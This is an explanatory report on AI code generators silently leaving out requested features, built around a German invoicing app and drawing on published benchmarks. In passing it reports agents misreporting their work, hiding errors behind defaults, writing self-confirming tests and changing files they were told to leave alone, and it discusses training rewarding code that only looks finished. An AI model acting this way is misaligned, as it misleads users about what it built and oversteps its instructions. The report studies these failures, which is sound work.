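# Silent omission of requirements by AI code generators, and how users who cannot read code can detect it

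## What silent omission is and who is exposed to it

Silent omission occurs when a finished AI-written program lacks something its user asked for or took for granted, and neither the program nor the AI system's account of its work gives any sign of the gap. People who cannot program have fewer ways to find such gaps than programmers do, and since 2025 they have begun to make software in large numbers. They describe what they want in ordinary language to a *code generator*, which may be a chatbot, a coding agent that edits files and runs commands on its own, or a website that builds apps on request.

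Suppose the owner of a small German firm wants an app for writing invoices, and gives a code generator six requirements. (A *requirement* is a statement of something the software must do or be, which the finished product either meets or fails.)

1. The interface is in German.
2. Amounts appear as 1.234,50 €.
3. Dates appear as DD.MM.YYYY.
4. The app handles value-added tax (VAT) at 19% and at 7%, the two main German rates.
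5. Invoice numbers are consecutive.
6. Payment is due in 14 days.

The app is ready within minutes, and it runs. The labels are in German, the amounts use a decimal comma, the invoice numbers count upward from 1, and payment is due within 14 days. But the dates are in American format, month first with slashes, and the only tax rate is 19%. The generator's closing message describes a complete invoicing app. The owner has no reason to doubt it and starts sending invoices.

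An invoice of 4 March 2026 now carries the date 03/04/2026. An American reads that as 4 March, but a German, used to seeing the day first, reads 3 April. A German customer who counts fourteen days from there will pay by 17 April instead of 18 March, a month late and in good faith. A bookkeeper may put the invoice in the wrong quarter. An invoice of 20 March comes out as 03/20/2026, which cannot be a German date because there is no twentieth month. But on 132 days of the year, all within the first twelve days of a month, swapping day and month gives a different valid date. An owner will therefore probably catch the error if they happen to try the app on the 20th, but may well miss it on the 4th.

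The missing tax rate is even harder to notice. Most of what the firm sells is taxed at 19%, so a trial invoice comes out right. Then a customer orders €1,000 worth of books, which Germany taxes at 7%, and the app adds €190 instead of €70.

The app meets four of the six requirements, so its *specification fidelity*, the share of requested requirements that the software meets, is 67%. That number depends on how the owner divided the request into requirements. If the two tax rates were listed separately, the same app would meet five out of seven, or 71%. Fidelity figures can therefore be compared only when they use the same list of requirements. A user who wants a rough estimate without checking everything can include a *canary requirement*, a small, easily checked requirement that shows whether the generator follows the request in detail.

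Three of the six requirements (the language, the amounts and the dates) belong to the German *locale*. A locale is the set of conventions for a language and place, which also includes sorting order and calendar.

### Crashes, disclosed omissions and silent ones

The owner might have discovered the missing 7% rate if the app had crashed when they entered a book. They would have known at once that something was wrong, and could have pasted the error message back to the generator and asked for a repair. Or the generator might have written at the end of its report that the app supports a single tax rate for now. This would be a *disclosed omission*, in which a requirement is missing and the generator tells the user. The owner could then insist on the second rate or write the few book invoices by hand. In the silent case, the app bills books at 19% without an error or a notice, so the owner doesn't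 know there is a decision to make.

Disclosure has to reach the person concerned. Code generators, like programmers, often leave notes about unfinished work inside the code. The owner of the invoicing app will never open the file and see such a note, so for them the omission is still silent.

Code generators may turn visible failures into silent ones. *AIRA* (2026), a framework for inspecting AI-written code, describes a pattern that engineers notice after long use of these tools: the code compiles and passes its tests, but when an error occurs, the program hides it and keeps running in a degraded state. It may catch every possible error with one general handler, or return an optimistic default value when it should have stopped. For example, an invoicing app that can't find a product's tax rate might assume 19% and print the invoice. Hiding an error is a different fault from omitting a requirement,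 but it removes the crash that would have exposed the omission. *AIRA* suggests that this pattern arises because a hidden error looks like continued success, though this explanation is more speculative than the pattern itself.

### Stated and unstated requirements

The owner wrote down six requirements and assumed many more. The invoices should still be there tomorrow. One customer should not be able to open another's invoice by changing a digit in the web address. The firm's tax number should be on every invoice, because German law requires a tax identifier. The six in the request are *stated requirements*, and the others, which come from the user's assumptions, local custom or the law, are *unstated requirements*.

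The two requirements go missing for different reasons. The request included the date format, but the generator failed to act on it. The request did not mention the tax number, so the generator either followed the ordinary invoices in its training data or added nothing. The owner can start by adding the tax number to the request. The date format was already there, so the owner has to check for it in the result.

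Locale falls between the two. Suppose the owner had asked only for a German interface. A developer in Hanover would have used German dates without being told, and might have been puzzled by a client who spelled it out. A reasonable person could say that a request for German labels also states a requirement for German dates, but a user who relies on that reading risks getting code that doesn't follow it.

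The clearest recent evidence on unstated requirements comes from security. *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026) tested three of Anthropic's Claude models against SOC 2, a standard that auditors use to judge how a company protects its customers' data. When the request did not mention security, the models wrote code that ran and would pass an ordinary test suite but lacked controls the standard calls for. Three of the sixteen original programs had serious holes, although all three had passed the study's first checklist. One left open a debugging tool that an outsider could use to run commands on the machine, and two gave users access to other people's files and personal data.

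Sixteen programs are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that recent models do it and that people looking for exactly this kind of fault can miss it. The study's remedy was to write down the unstated requirements in a file of rules, generated from a list of security controls, which the coding agent reads before it starts. This gives the generator the information it lacked, but it may still not follow every rule, which is the problem the owner had with the dates.

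### Why exposure depends on the user

A programmer who receives the invoicing app can open the code and find the line that sets the date format to American English, which an experienced reader will recognise as a default that nobody chose. The programmer can also write a small test that creates an invoice for a book and compares the tax with €70. The owner can check only what appears on the screen and what the generator reports.

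The owner does know the right answer, though. Testers call a source for the correct result a *test oracle*, and here it is the original request or any old invoice. The owner can also check the program without reading code, by creating an invoice for a book and looking at the tax line. This is an *acceptance test*, a check by or for the user that the finished product meets a requirement. But a programmer can notice the single tax rate while reading the code for another reason, whereas the owner has to suspect the problem before testing for it. The test also applies only to the current version, since a later change, such as a new logo, may introduce a *regression*, the loss of something that used to work.

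Much therefore depends on how people check the software. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, coined the term *vibe coding* in February 2025 for making software while forgetting that the code exists, and its use has since spread. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 266 sources and separated a minimum definition from a stricter one. Under the minimum definition, a person states intent in natural language and a model writes and revises the code. Under the stricter one, the person also does little or no line-by-line reading and accepts the result mainly on its behaviour. This report always uses the term in the strict sense, to mean making software by describing it to an AI and judging the result by using it, without reading the code. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) draws the line in the same place, so a programmer who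 has reviewed, tested and understood every AI-written line is not vibe coding.

On this definition, the practice depends on how people work as well as on their ability, and many programmers do it too. *Good Vibrations?* (Pimenova, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2025) draws on 134 Reddit and LinkedIn posts with more than 5,000 comments, and on interviews with 11 practitioners. It describes checking in vibe coding as improvised, with users adjusting only when the outcome differs from what they wanted. That is a sensible way to deal with crashes, but it doesn't catch silent omissions, because the user sees no difference. A programmer who works this way is as exposed as the invoicing owner while the code goes unread, but can read it when a doubt arises.

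The generator's report can only partly make up the difference, since it comes from the same system that left the requirement out. If that system lost track of the 7% rate while writing the app, it has probably lost track of it in the report too. A line saying that all tests passed offers limited reassurance. Michels and colleagues warn that a model working toward a passing test suite will write tests that confirm the code it has just produced instead of tests that could prove it wrong. For example, an app that applies only the 19% rate will pass every test that uses that rate.

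The best evidence against this worry is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyzes about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached what the company calls verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other occupations. The rates of at least partial success were 89% and 88%. These small gaps suggest that being able to read code may matter little.

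Verified success requires a classifier's judgment that the person got what they set out to get, plus one hard sign such as passing tests, saved work or explicit approval from the user. The session that produced the invoicing app could meet both conditions, because the owner was pleased and said so. A comparison using this measure can show that non-programmers get software that runs and that they like, but it can detect almost none of the missing requirements that nobody noticed. Anthropic notes that it cannot observe what happens to the code afterwards.

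In the same data, people made about 70% of the planning decisions in an average session, on what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, on how to build it. Whenever the user does not see an execution decision, a default can replace a requirement. Knowledge of the subject also helped. Sessions in which the user seemed a novice at the task reached verified success 15% of the time, against 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. An accountant who has never programmed can be rated an expert on an accounting task, and an owner who knows VAT well has a better chance of seeing that a tax line is wrong.

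Computing knowledge may still matter. The laboratory study *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026) links it, along with writing skill, to proficiency at coding with AI. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) examined whether business users can detect flaws in AI-written analyses, even when warned and rewarded for suspicion.

### How many people build software this way

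Nobody has a good count of people who cannot program and who make software with AI. The available figures each measure something nearby.

The closest figure comes from Lovable, a Swedish website that builds apps from a description. According to The Next Web's *Lovable hit $500 million in revenue with 146 employees*, 80% of its builders describe themselves as non-technical, and users have created more than 50 million projects and add about a million each week. These are the company's own unaudited numbers, and a project may be just an abandoned experiment. But people also use the site to build online shops, inventory systems and customer databases, and in Lovable's *A first look at the build economy*, over half of survey respondents said they were building a business. Michels and colleagues put v0, a competing service from Vercel, at 4 million users by late 2025, without a breakdown by skill.

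Figures for coding agents are larger but fit the question less well. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that its agent, Codex, had more than 5 million weekly users in June 2026, about 20% of whom were "knowledge workers" and not developers. These roughly one million people mainly use it for reports and spreadsheets. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the number of non-developers with individual accounts grew 137-fold between August 2025 and early June 2026. The underlying paper, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), classified users by the kind of request they made most often in the previous 30 days. Under this rule, a programmer who mostly drafts memos with Codex is a non-developer, and a florist who spends the month building an ordering app is a developer. The non-developer count may therefore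 leave out people who build software but cannot read code.

*Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026), by Germany's digital industry association Bitkom, is a representative survey based on telephone interviews with 1,003 people aged 16 and over. Of these, 58% used AI, and 10% of the users used it for programming. That is about 6% of the population in that age range, but the figure is based on about 58 respondents and includes professionals. In *Software im KI Zeitalter* (2026), the German informatics society (Gesellschaft für Informatik) accepts that people with no computing background can now build simple software by vibe coding, but does not estimate how many such people there are.

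The worldwide total is probably in the millions, though this is an inference from Lovable's figures and the existence of several rivals. Where these people live also matters. The Next Web lists Brazil, Europe and India alongside the United States among Lovable's largest groups of paying users, and the fastest growth is in Colombia, Mexico and across Africa. Colombians and Mexicans, like Germans, usually write the day before the month.

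## How often and why stated requirements go missing

The invoicing app was missing two of the six requirements its owner had written down. Published measurements of such losses range from about 3% of requirements to about 40% of instructions, and much of that range comes from differences in what researchers counted. Some looked for traces of an instruction in the code, while others clicked through a finished app and recorded every feature that failed, whether it was missing or broken.

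### Instructions that agents follow always or never

Programmers who work with coding agents often keep a file of standing instructions in the project, such as how to name things or which tests to write. The agent loads this file at the start of each session. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) checked whether agents follow these instructions. They collected 621 versions of such files and 6,541 commits (saved changes to the code) that GitHub Copilot, Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex had made in 268 projects while those files applied.

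A language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from the files. The researchers kept the 6,552 that the model classed as explicit, concrete and checkable from the files as they stand after a commit. This excluded instructions to run a style checker, for example, because the finished code doesn't show whether the agent ran it. Another model wrote a small checking script for each remaining instruction. Of these instructions, 2,053 had both an acceptable script and at least one commit they applied to, which gave 18,594 instruction-commit pairs.

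Instructions had an average compliance rate of 59.8% and a median of 100%. The two figures differ so much because agents followed 1,116 instructions (54.4%) every time and 766 (37.3%) not once, with mixed results on only 171 (8.3%). The average therefore doesn't mean that an agent forgets any given instruction four times out of ten. If the German date format is one of the instructions that agents never follow, the user will probably gain little by asking for it again in the same words.

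Some of this split may come from the method, because the median instruction had only three applicable commits, and 540 instructions had just one, which can only give a score of 0% or 100%. But among the 819 instructions with at least five commits, 86.2% still scored at one extreme or the other, so small samples explain only a little of the split.

The checking scripts are a bigger worry. One of the researchers read 94 of them and judged that only 71.3% checked what the instruction called for. The most common fault was treating an example from the file, such as a particular file name, as a literal requirement. Such a script tends to fail every commit, which makes it look as if agents never follow the instruction. Other scripts pass commits that contain nothing to check. With this many faulty scripts, the 37.3% could be far from the true figure, and the real split may be less sharp.

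The study also has no comparison group of agents working without the file, so an agent that names variables in the usual way gets credit for obeying an instruction it would have satisfied anyway. A failed check may also mean that the agent did something wrong, not that it left something out. Still, these agents were doing real work, and for a large minority of the written instructions, the scripts found no sign of any effect.

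### Features missing from finished software

*AI-Generated Code Issues* (Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to counting omissions alone. The researchers drew on 914 commits whose messages seemed to blame an AI tool for a fault, 299 shared conversations in which ChatGPT appeared to apologise for a mistake, and interviews with 20 people who code with AI. After removing false alarms, they sorted the problems into 87 types. In 50 cases the AI had left out some of the required functionality, and half the interviewees had experienced this.

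Those 50 cases make up about 6% of the roughly 870 commits, message exchanges and interview passages that described a real problem. This share of complaints cannot show how often code generators leave things out, because nobody counted the code that gave no trouble. The count also excludes silent omissions, which matter most here, because developers had to notice a missing feature before they could complain about it.

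*WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 369 requests that people had typed into an internal copy of Code Arena, a site where users compare apps made by different models. Each model built an app for every request, 6,273 apps in all. Three models drafted a checklist for each request, and human experts validated the merged version. The final checklists contained 5,088 criteria, an average of 13.8 per request. An AI agent then explored each app as a software tester would, without seeing the checklist. A second agent used the recorded evidence to decide whether the app met each criterion.

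The best models met about 97% of the criteria, the weakest about 88%, and the average was about 94%. These scores are high and come close to measuring specification fidelity, but not every unmet criterion is an omission. The judge gave credit only for what the evidence showed, so a criterion could go unmet because the feature was missing, because it was broken, or because the exploring agent never reached it. When Gemini 3.7 Flash replaced Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, the average rose to about 97%, which nearly halved the number of unmet criteria. Half of the requests were also no longer than 105 characters, which is too short to spell out a dozen requirements, so part of the checklist must rest on interpretation.

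Scores were much lower on a test with fuller specifications. *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 app specifications written from the viewpoint of a non-technical user. Each model had up to five hours to build each app and could use a terminal and a browser. A browser agent then tested 6 to 23 workflows in each app, such as creating an account, writing a post and signing out. A workflow passed if at least 90% of its steps succeeded. In March 2026, the best of 16 models, GPT-5.3-Codex, passed 61.8% of the workflows on the 50 specifications used for the final test. Stronger models have since appeared, so the best score today is very likely higher.

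This score also counts failures of every kind, but Tran and colleagues broke them down by cause. In apps that started, 46.7% of failed workflows failed because the model had not built a feature the specification asked for. Another 20.4% failed because of faulty sign-up, login or user roles, and 14.8% because the app blocked something it should have allowed. If GPT-5.3-Codex's failures had these causes in the same proportions as those of the 16 models combined, missing features caused about 18% of its workflows to fail.

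The 18% figure is a rough estimate, because the share of missing features differed between models and reached 58.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also doesn't mean that 18% of the requirements were missing, since one absent feature can make several workflows fail. But a ten-step workflow can pass with one failed step, so the American date on an otherwise working invoice could be missed.

The study with the lowest scores provides the weakest evidence about stated requirements. In *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 16 mostly older models to recreate 38 existing software projects from short descriptions, and none passed more than 45% of the functional tests. The models had to write each project in a single pass without running it. The tests were based on the original project's behaviour, which the description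 only summarised, so some of them probably checked things that nobody had asked for. Still, 82.8% of the failures occurred in code that had installed and loaded successfully, so software that starts may still fail to do what it should.

### From single requirements to a complete app

An owner usually wants every requirement met, but a code generator that keeps 95% of requirements can still leave most apps incomplete. If a generator keeps each requirement with probability *p*, independently of the others, it keeps all *n* requirements with probability *p*ⁿ. For an app with 20 requirements, the chance that all are kept is 67% when *p* is 98%, and 36% when *p* is 95%.

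| Chance of keeping each requirement | All 6 survive | All 20 survive | All 50 survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94% | 82% | 61% |
| 98% | 89% | 67% | 36% |
| 95% | 74% | 36% | 8% |

To have a 90% chance of getting all 20 requirements, the owner would need a generator that meets each one 99.5% of the time. The average model in *WebCraftBench* met 94% of nearly 14 criteria per request, so the formula predicts that about 43% of the apps met every criterion. For the best models, it predicts about two thirds.

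*GameASG-Bench* (2026) reports both kinds of figure for the same software. It tested nine AI coding setups on 47 game-building tasks. Depending on the setup, an average of 97.7% to 99.6% of the source-code checks passed, but only 14.9% to 55.3% of the tasks passed every required check. The formula may account for only part of this gap, because the source-code averages leave out the benchmark's second level of checks.

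The formula assumes that each requirement is met or omitted independently of the others, which is doubtful. One reason is that a single setting often controls dates, amounts and sorting order, so an app tends to meet or miss all three requirements together. This makes complete apps more common than the formula predicts, but incomplete apps omit more requirements on average. If all 20 requirements were always met or omitted together, a 95% chance of meeting each one would mean a 95% chance of a complete app.

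Some requirements are also more likely to be kept than others, which has the opposite effect. Suppose a generator always keeps 19 requirements and never keeps the twentieth, much like the all-or-nothing pattern that Voria and colleagues found. The average is again 95%, but no app is complete. So when a generator keeps an average of 95% of 20 requirements, the chance of a complete app could be anywhere from 0% to 95%.

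An average of 98% is more informative. It means an average of 0.4 requirements go missing per app. Even if each missing requirement came from a different app, only 40% of apps would be incomplete, so at least 60% must be complete.

Finally, the chance of keeping each requirement may depend on how many there are. *ANCHOR* (2026) tests coding agents on sets of linked requirements, such as when one step must follow another or one rule takes priority over another. A task's size is the number of requirements plus the number of links between them. In Cline, a coding tool, agents satisfied every item in 9.4% of tasks of size 8 to 16, but in only 2.7% of tasks of size 29 to 46. In OpenCode, another coding tool, the rate fell from 11.2% to 4.2%.

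The success rate falls steeply as tasks grow, but less steeply than it would if every requirement and link had the same independent chance of being met. Under that assumption, a success rate of 9.4% at size 12 would imply less than 0.1% at size 37. The actual rate is about forty times the implied one. Either failures cluster in certain tasks, or individual requirements in large tasks are easier to meet. The formula is a good reason not to assume that an app meets a long list of requirements because it meets most of them, but it cannot predict how many apps will be complete.

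### Whether requirements compete with each other

One common explanation is that the more requirements a request contains, the less attention the model gives to each. The best-known experiment on this is *Constraint decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, 2026), in which agents were asked to build the server side of a small blogging site, the part that stores articles and comments and answers requests from the browser. The server always had to perform the same 19 operations, defined in a formal specification, and 291 automatic checks tested the result.

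The researchers varied how the agent had to build it. In the simplest version, they specified only the web framework, the ready-made code on which a server is built. In others, they added up to three more requirements: code organised in layers, a particular database, and a particular library for working with that database. Across eight frameworks, this produced 80 tasks.

For the eight combinations of model and agent software that did reasonably well at the start, the share of passed checks fell by an average of 30 percentage points, from about 78% with no extra demands to about 49% with all three. The smallest drop was 17 points and the largest was about 45.

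The software worked less well when the agents were given extra demands, but they generally built what those demands described. The term "constraint decay" can therefore mislead, because it suggests that the agents forgot them. Separate scripts checked whether each program used the required structure, database and library, and a program that broke a demand scored zero. Removing this penalty changed no combination's score by more than 2.7 points. Dente and colleagues also classified the 194 failed runs of one model, Qwen3-Coder-Next. Only 1.0% failed by violating a demand and 9.3% by leaving the implementation incomplete. In 70.6%, the server started and then behaved wrongly. The scripts only searched the code for telltale patterns, so they could miss a program that loads the required library without using it, but they would have to miss many violations to change this conclusion.

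The kind of requirement also explains more than the number of requirements. On average, requiring the PostgreSQL database lowered scores by 19.3 points and requiring the layered organisation lowered them by 9.1, while requiring a particular database library lowered them by no more than 1.5. The library's small effect suggests that requirements don't simply each use up a share of a model's fixed attention. GPT-5.2 even scored higher with all three requirements than with two, 48.0% against 27.1%, perhaps because naming the library settled a choice that the request had left open.

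Agents seem to have trouble coordinating requirements. In *ANCHOR*, they respected a smaller share of the links between requirements as the number of links in a group grew. In Cline, compliance fell from 54.3% to 44.0% as that number rose from one to four, while compliance with single requirements showed no such steady decline. *ANCHOR* notes that this association does not prove that the links caused the failures. Similarly, in *MTAC-IFBench* (2026), a test of coding agents over several rounds of instructions, models almost always complied with isolated constraints such as a file path or a text encoding, but did much worse on constraints that required planning across the whole program.

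This may explain how a German date format can get lost even though it looks like a small, isolated requirement. Unlike a file path, which has to be right in one place, a date format has to be right on the invoice, in the list of invoices, in the search box and in the exported spreadsheet, and the model may write these parts at different times. However, none of these studies tested dates, and they used technical requirements that a person who cannot program would rarely state.

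### Habits and rewards from training

A second explanation is that common patterns in the training data override the request. If most of the code a model learned from puts the month first in dates, the model may do so even when the user asked for something else. The all-or-nothing pattern in instruction files fits this explanation, because an instruction that matches the model's defaults would always seem to work, while one that goes against them might never work.

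Tufano and colleagues quote a developer who had to repair a feature because Copilot "was sorting poll options alphabetically for no reason". In another of their cases, Copilot updated a software library to a new version and invented the checksum, the code that confirms a download is genuine. The model could not have worked out the right value from the project, so it supplied one that looked right.

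Dente and colleagues found that agents passed 51.4% of the checks with the web framework Express and 18.5% with Hono, a framework with similar commands. The researchers suggest that Hono needed a setup step that may be rare in training data. This explanation is a guess, and it would mean that the agents lacked skill with something unusual rather than that they ignored a request.

Researchers could easily test this explanation directly by requesting the same app many times, half with American dates and half with German ones, and comparing how often the generator omits each format. If habit is the cause, it should omit the German format far more often. None of the studies described here made this comparison, so the explanation is plausible but remains a conjecture.

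The third explanation is that training may reward incomplete code. Developers train models partly by letting them attempt tasks, scoring the results automatically and reinforcing whatever scored well. It is easy to check automatically whether code runs and passes a set of tests. If the tests don't cover the second tax rate, code that omits it scores as well as code that includes it, and the model may learn to produce code that only looks finished.

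Some of the evidence is consistent with this. In *Vibe Code Bench*, every app from the top five models started, but only 8.8% passed all workflows. However, starting an app would be easier than getting everything in it right under any kind of training.

Comparing successive models might give a better clue. If training favours what is easy to reward, newer models should improve most in what graders notice first. In *WebCraftBench*, the score for visual appeal rose from 44.7 out of 100 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 53.5 for Claude Opus 5, and from 48.7 for GPT-5.5 to 59.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of functional criteria met barely changed, falling from 97.6% to 96.7% for the Claude models and rising from 94.6% to 95.4% for the GPT models.

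Polish seems to have improved while fidelity did not, but this pattern depends on the judge, which was Claude Opus 4.8 itself. When Gemini 3.7 Flash was the judge, the newer Claude model scored higher than the older one, at 99.2% against 98.4%. Scores this close to 100% also leave little room for improvement. The results are consistent with the reward explanation but are weak evidence for it. A proper test would need models that differ only in what their training rewarded.

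### Why the loss is silent

Missing requirements go unnoticed partly because they often cause no error. A program reports an error when something it tries to do fails. An app with a single tax rate never tries to look up a second one, so nothing fails when it charges 19% tax on a book. A missing feature tends to cause an error only when another part of the program depends on it.

The generator could still mention the missing requirement in its closing message, but only if it took the requirement into account while working. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) gave an agent tasks in business software, such as creating orders and invoices. The agent did simple tasks well, but on tasks with many rules it sometimes ignored a constraint altogether. The researchers describe such constraints as "dropped before reasoning even begins". The agent was also overconfident, taking the fact that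 its code ran as proof that it had completed the task.

In other cases the agent's message is plainly false. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) collects incidents with coding agents. One agent repeatedly claimed to have undone an unauthorized configuration change when it had not. Another presented code as ready for use although the agent had introduced 16 serious security holes. A third was told not to modify any existing code but changed core configuration files, which was discovered because the system would no longer start. These incidents show that an agent's account of its work can be wrong in ways that matter, but not how often this happens.

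A generator that tests its own work should catch some omissions before the user sees the app. Tran and colleagues found that models which used the browser more while building an app tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.72 across the 16 models. GPT-5.2 made 26.4 browser calls per app and passed 53.5% of the workflows, while GPT-5.2-Codex made 9.4 calls and passed 37.9%. Testing may well have improved the scores, but better models may also test more.

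Automatically generated tests can miss the same requirements that the code generator missed. When Pan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 repair its programs once using such tests, its functional score fell from 41.8% to 37.7%. They suspect that the tests gave an incomplete or biased picture of what needed fixing.

It is unknown how many omissions are silent. The studies that measured omission rates examined code or running apps and did not score what the generator told the user. If a generator left out the second tax rate, *Vibe Code Bench* would record the same failure whether or not the generator told the user.

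Training may also discourage generators from reporting gaps, for instance if human graders preferred messages that describe a complete app over messages that list what is missing. None of the studies described here tested this conjecture.

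## Stating local requirements so that they get built

A request for an invoicing app never covers everything the app has to do. It may leave out the paper size, the order of the customer list or the time zone that determines when a day ends. Unless the code generator prompts the user for these details, it uses its defaults. For a user in Germany or Colombia, those may be another country's conventions.

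### What generators do when a convention goes unsaid

AI code generators meet some requirements that users leave unstated. *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* reports that models asked for a login service, with no mention of security, still stored passwords in scrambled form, because programmers normally write a login that way. But when asked for a program that puts files into cloud storage, the models left out protective settings that need separate commands and whose absence causes no error. The paper proposes that an unstated requirement tends to survive if it is part of how people usually write that kind of code. This explanation came after the results, which covered only four tasks, so it is still a hypothesis.

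Agents have defaults in purely technical matters too. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) recorded which of several equivalent solutions coding agents chose when the project contained no relevant example to copy. For one kind of choice, the agents defaulted to a lookup table.

If local conventions work the same way, a generator will supply the ones that are common in the code it learned from, and much of that code comes from projects run in English. *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 300 coding tasks, 30 in each of ten languages: Arabic, Chinese, Czech, German, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Serbian, Spanish and Turkish. Native-speaking programmers wrote most of the tasks from problems they had encountered. An AI agent drafted about a tenth, which people then reviewed. Each request leaves a local convention unstated, and automatic tests check whether the finished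 program follows it. The convention had to be one that ordinary adults or programmers in the country would know. If a task involved law or medicine, the request had to cite or attach the exact reference.

One of the German tasks resembles the invoicing app. A wholesaler wants a program that assigns each product on a list its VAT rate, 7% or 19%, under German tax law as of 1 January 2026. A student employee has written a draft, but the tax department has found mistakes in it. The request includes two sample results, rye bread at 7% and dry red wine at 19%.

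The request leaves out the main difficulty, which is how German forms words. In a German compound noun, the last part names the thing and the earlier part describes it. A *Buchregal* is a shelf (*Regal*) for books (*Buch*). Germany taxes the shelf at 19%, but a program that searches product names for *Buch* would give it the 7% rate for books. A German reader splits the word without thinking, but the program has to find the last part, work out what kind of product it names, and then assign a rate. Six models made five attempts each, and fewer than a third of the 30 succeeded.

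GPT-5.5, the best of the six models, succeeded in 63.1% of its attempts across all 300 tasks. German and Hindi were the hardest languages for each of the top three models, with success rates of about 50% to 53%. Kim and colleagues also gave these three models English translations of the requests in three of the languages. The translations changed success rates by at most 7 percentage points, so a German user would probably gain little by writing the request in English.

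The benchmark's tasks are probably harder than a random sample of local software, so these scores do not mean that a third of all local software is wrong. The researchers work for LILT, a language-services company, which chose task writers for their ability to challenge language models. Fewer than 10% of candidates passed that assessment. LILT (2026) announced the benchmark under the heading of its AI data services, so it also has an interest in showing that models struggle outside English. The German score is especially weak evidence about date formats, because only 3 of the 30 German tasks are in the category that includes date and number formats. More than half, including the VAT task, are in a mixed category of cultural problems.

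One comparison in the study exaggerates the difficulty further. On 19 hard tasks from the new benchmark, the top three models scored between 10.5% and 35.8% with reasoning switched on. On 19 hard tasks from an older, English-only benchmark, they scored between 60.0% and 65.3%. But Kim and colleagues had classed the new benchmark's tasks as hard because these models and three others had failed at them, so low scores were almost certain.

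The benchmark does show that leading models often fail at tasks that depend on conventions local people take for granted. The tasks look sound, since the reviewers rejected about a quarter of those they examined and checked that an agent could work out every tested behaviour from the request, the data or common local knowledge. Scores have since risen. LILT's *Multilingual Evaluation Surface*, a public leaderboard, lists Claude Opus 5 at 73.7%, Gemini 3.8 Flash at 67.3% and GPT-5.6-Sol at 64.5%, so even the best of these fails more than a quarter of the time.

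### How much it helps to state a requirement

The obvious remedy is to state the convention in the request. Researchers have tested this mostly on software that does not involve local conventions, so much of the evidence applies to date formats and tax rates only by analogy.

Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, had 72 people write a short program with ChatGPT-4o. Half wrote a program that suggests free meeting slots, and half wrote one that checks whether a set of requests fits the available resources. One group of 24 prompted the model however they liked. A second group first filled in a light template with headings such as goal, inputs, outputs, constraints and assumptions. A third group filled in a longer template, which also asked what must always be true, what the program must never do, what happens in unusual cases and which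 result to prefer when several are valid. They then ran 33 hidden tests on each program.

Programs from the first group failed 21.5 of the 33 tests on average. The average fell to 19.7 with the light template (8.7% lower) and to 11.4 with the longer one (47.2% lower). Under each heading, both templates gave a short general instruction, such as to list the constraints on valid behaviour, but the participants had to work out the actual rules themselves. Questions about specific kinds of rules therefore helped much more than a tidy layout did. Even so, only one of the 24 programs in the third group passed every test.

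The size of the effect is uncertain. The hidden tests covered the stated task and rules the researchers considered plausible for it, which are the kind the longer template asks about. The three groups differed clearly in a simple comparison, but in a model that adjusted for the task, the longer template's advantage was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The study used ChatGPT-4o, which is now an old model, and the participants had all taken a course on writing requirements, unlike most people who build apps by describing them.

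Participants who wrote no specification overestimated the share of hidden tests their program would pass by about 23 percentage points, although every program had passed its author's own tests. Those who used the longer template underestimated it by about 22 points. Writing down the rules seems to have made people aware of what could be missing.

*Specification Before Generation* (Dhuri, 2026) used 50 programming tasks that were closer to the invoicing app, covering money, dates and times, repeated requests, and access to accounts. Dhuri wrote a single 267-word text with rules for all of these subjects. Five models from five companies did each task twice, once with the text before the request and once without it. Dhuri registered the hypotheses and analysis method in advance and kept the first program each model produced.

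Automatic checks found 148 faults in the 250 programs written without the text and 23 in the 250 written with it. Faults in handling money fell the most, from 66 to 8. Computers often store fractions in a binary form that cannot represent €0.10 exactly, so sums can be slightly off and round to the wrong cent. The text included an instruction to use exact decimals or whole cents instead. Faults in handling repeated requests fell from 32 to 2. An example of such a fault is charging a customer twice when a payment message arrives twice. Faults in dates and times fell from 31 to 5, and faults in access to accounts from 19 to 8.

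Two of the tasks described a time-zone problem in the request itself, for example that a nightly job must run at 02:30 New York time even when the clocks change. None of the 20 programs for these two tasks had a time-zone fault, with or without Dhuri's text. This suggests that a sentence in the request can have the same effect as a general set of rules, though two tasks are a very small sample.

The checks looked for the same faults that the text warned against, and Dhuri also promotes the text in a book. But a security scanner developed by other people found a similar drop, from 53 serious or moderately serious problems without the text to 11 with it. A bigger weakness is that Dhuri did not test whether the programs worked as intended. The experiment also had no comparison text of the same length without rules, which might by itself have made the models a little more careful. Exact sums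 and time zones matter to an invoicing app, but the experiment did not cover how amounts and dates appear on the screen.

The text helped most with models whose defaults were weakest. Gemini 3.1 Pro's faults fell from 44 to 9, while GPT-5.6-Sol's fell from 12 to 4. Users of app-building websites often don't know which model is writing their app, so they have reason to state even the requirements that a good model might meet without being told.

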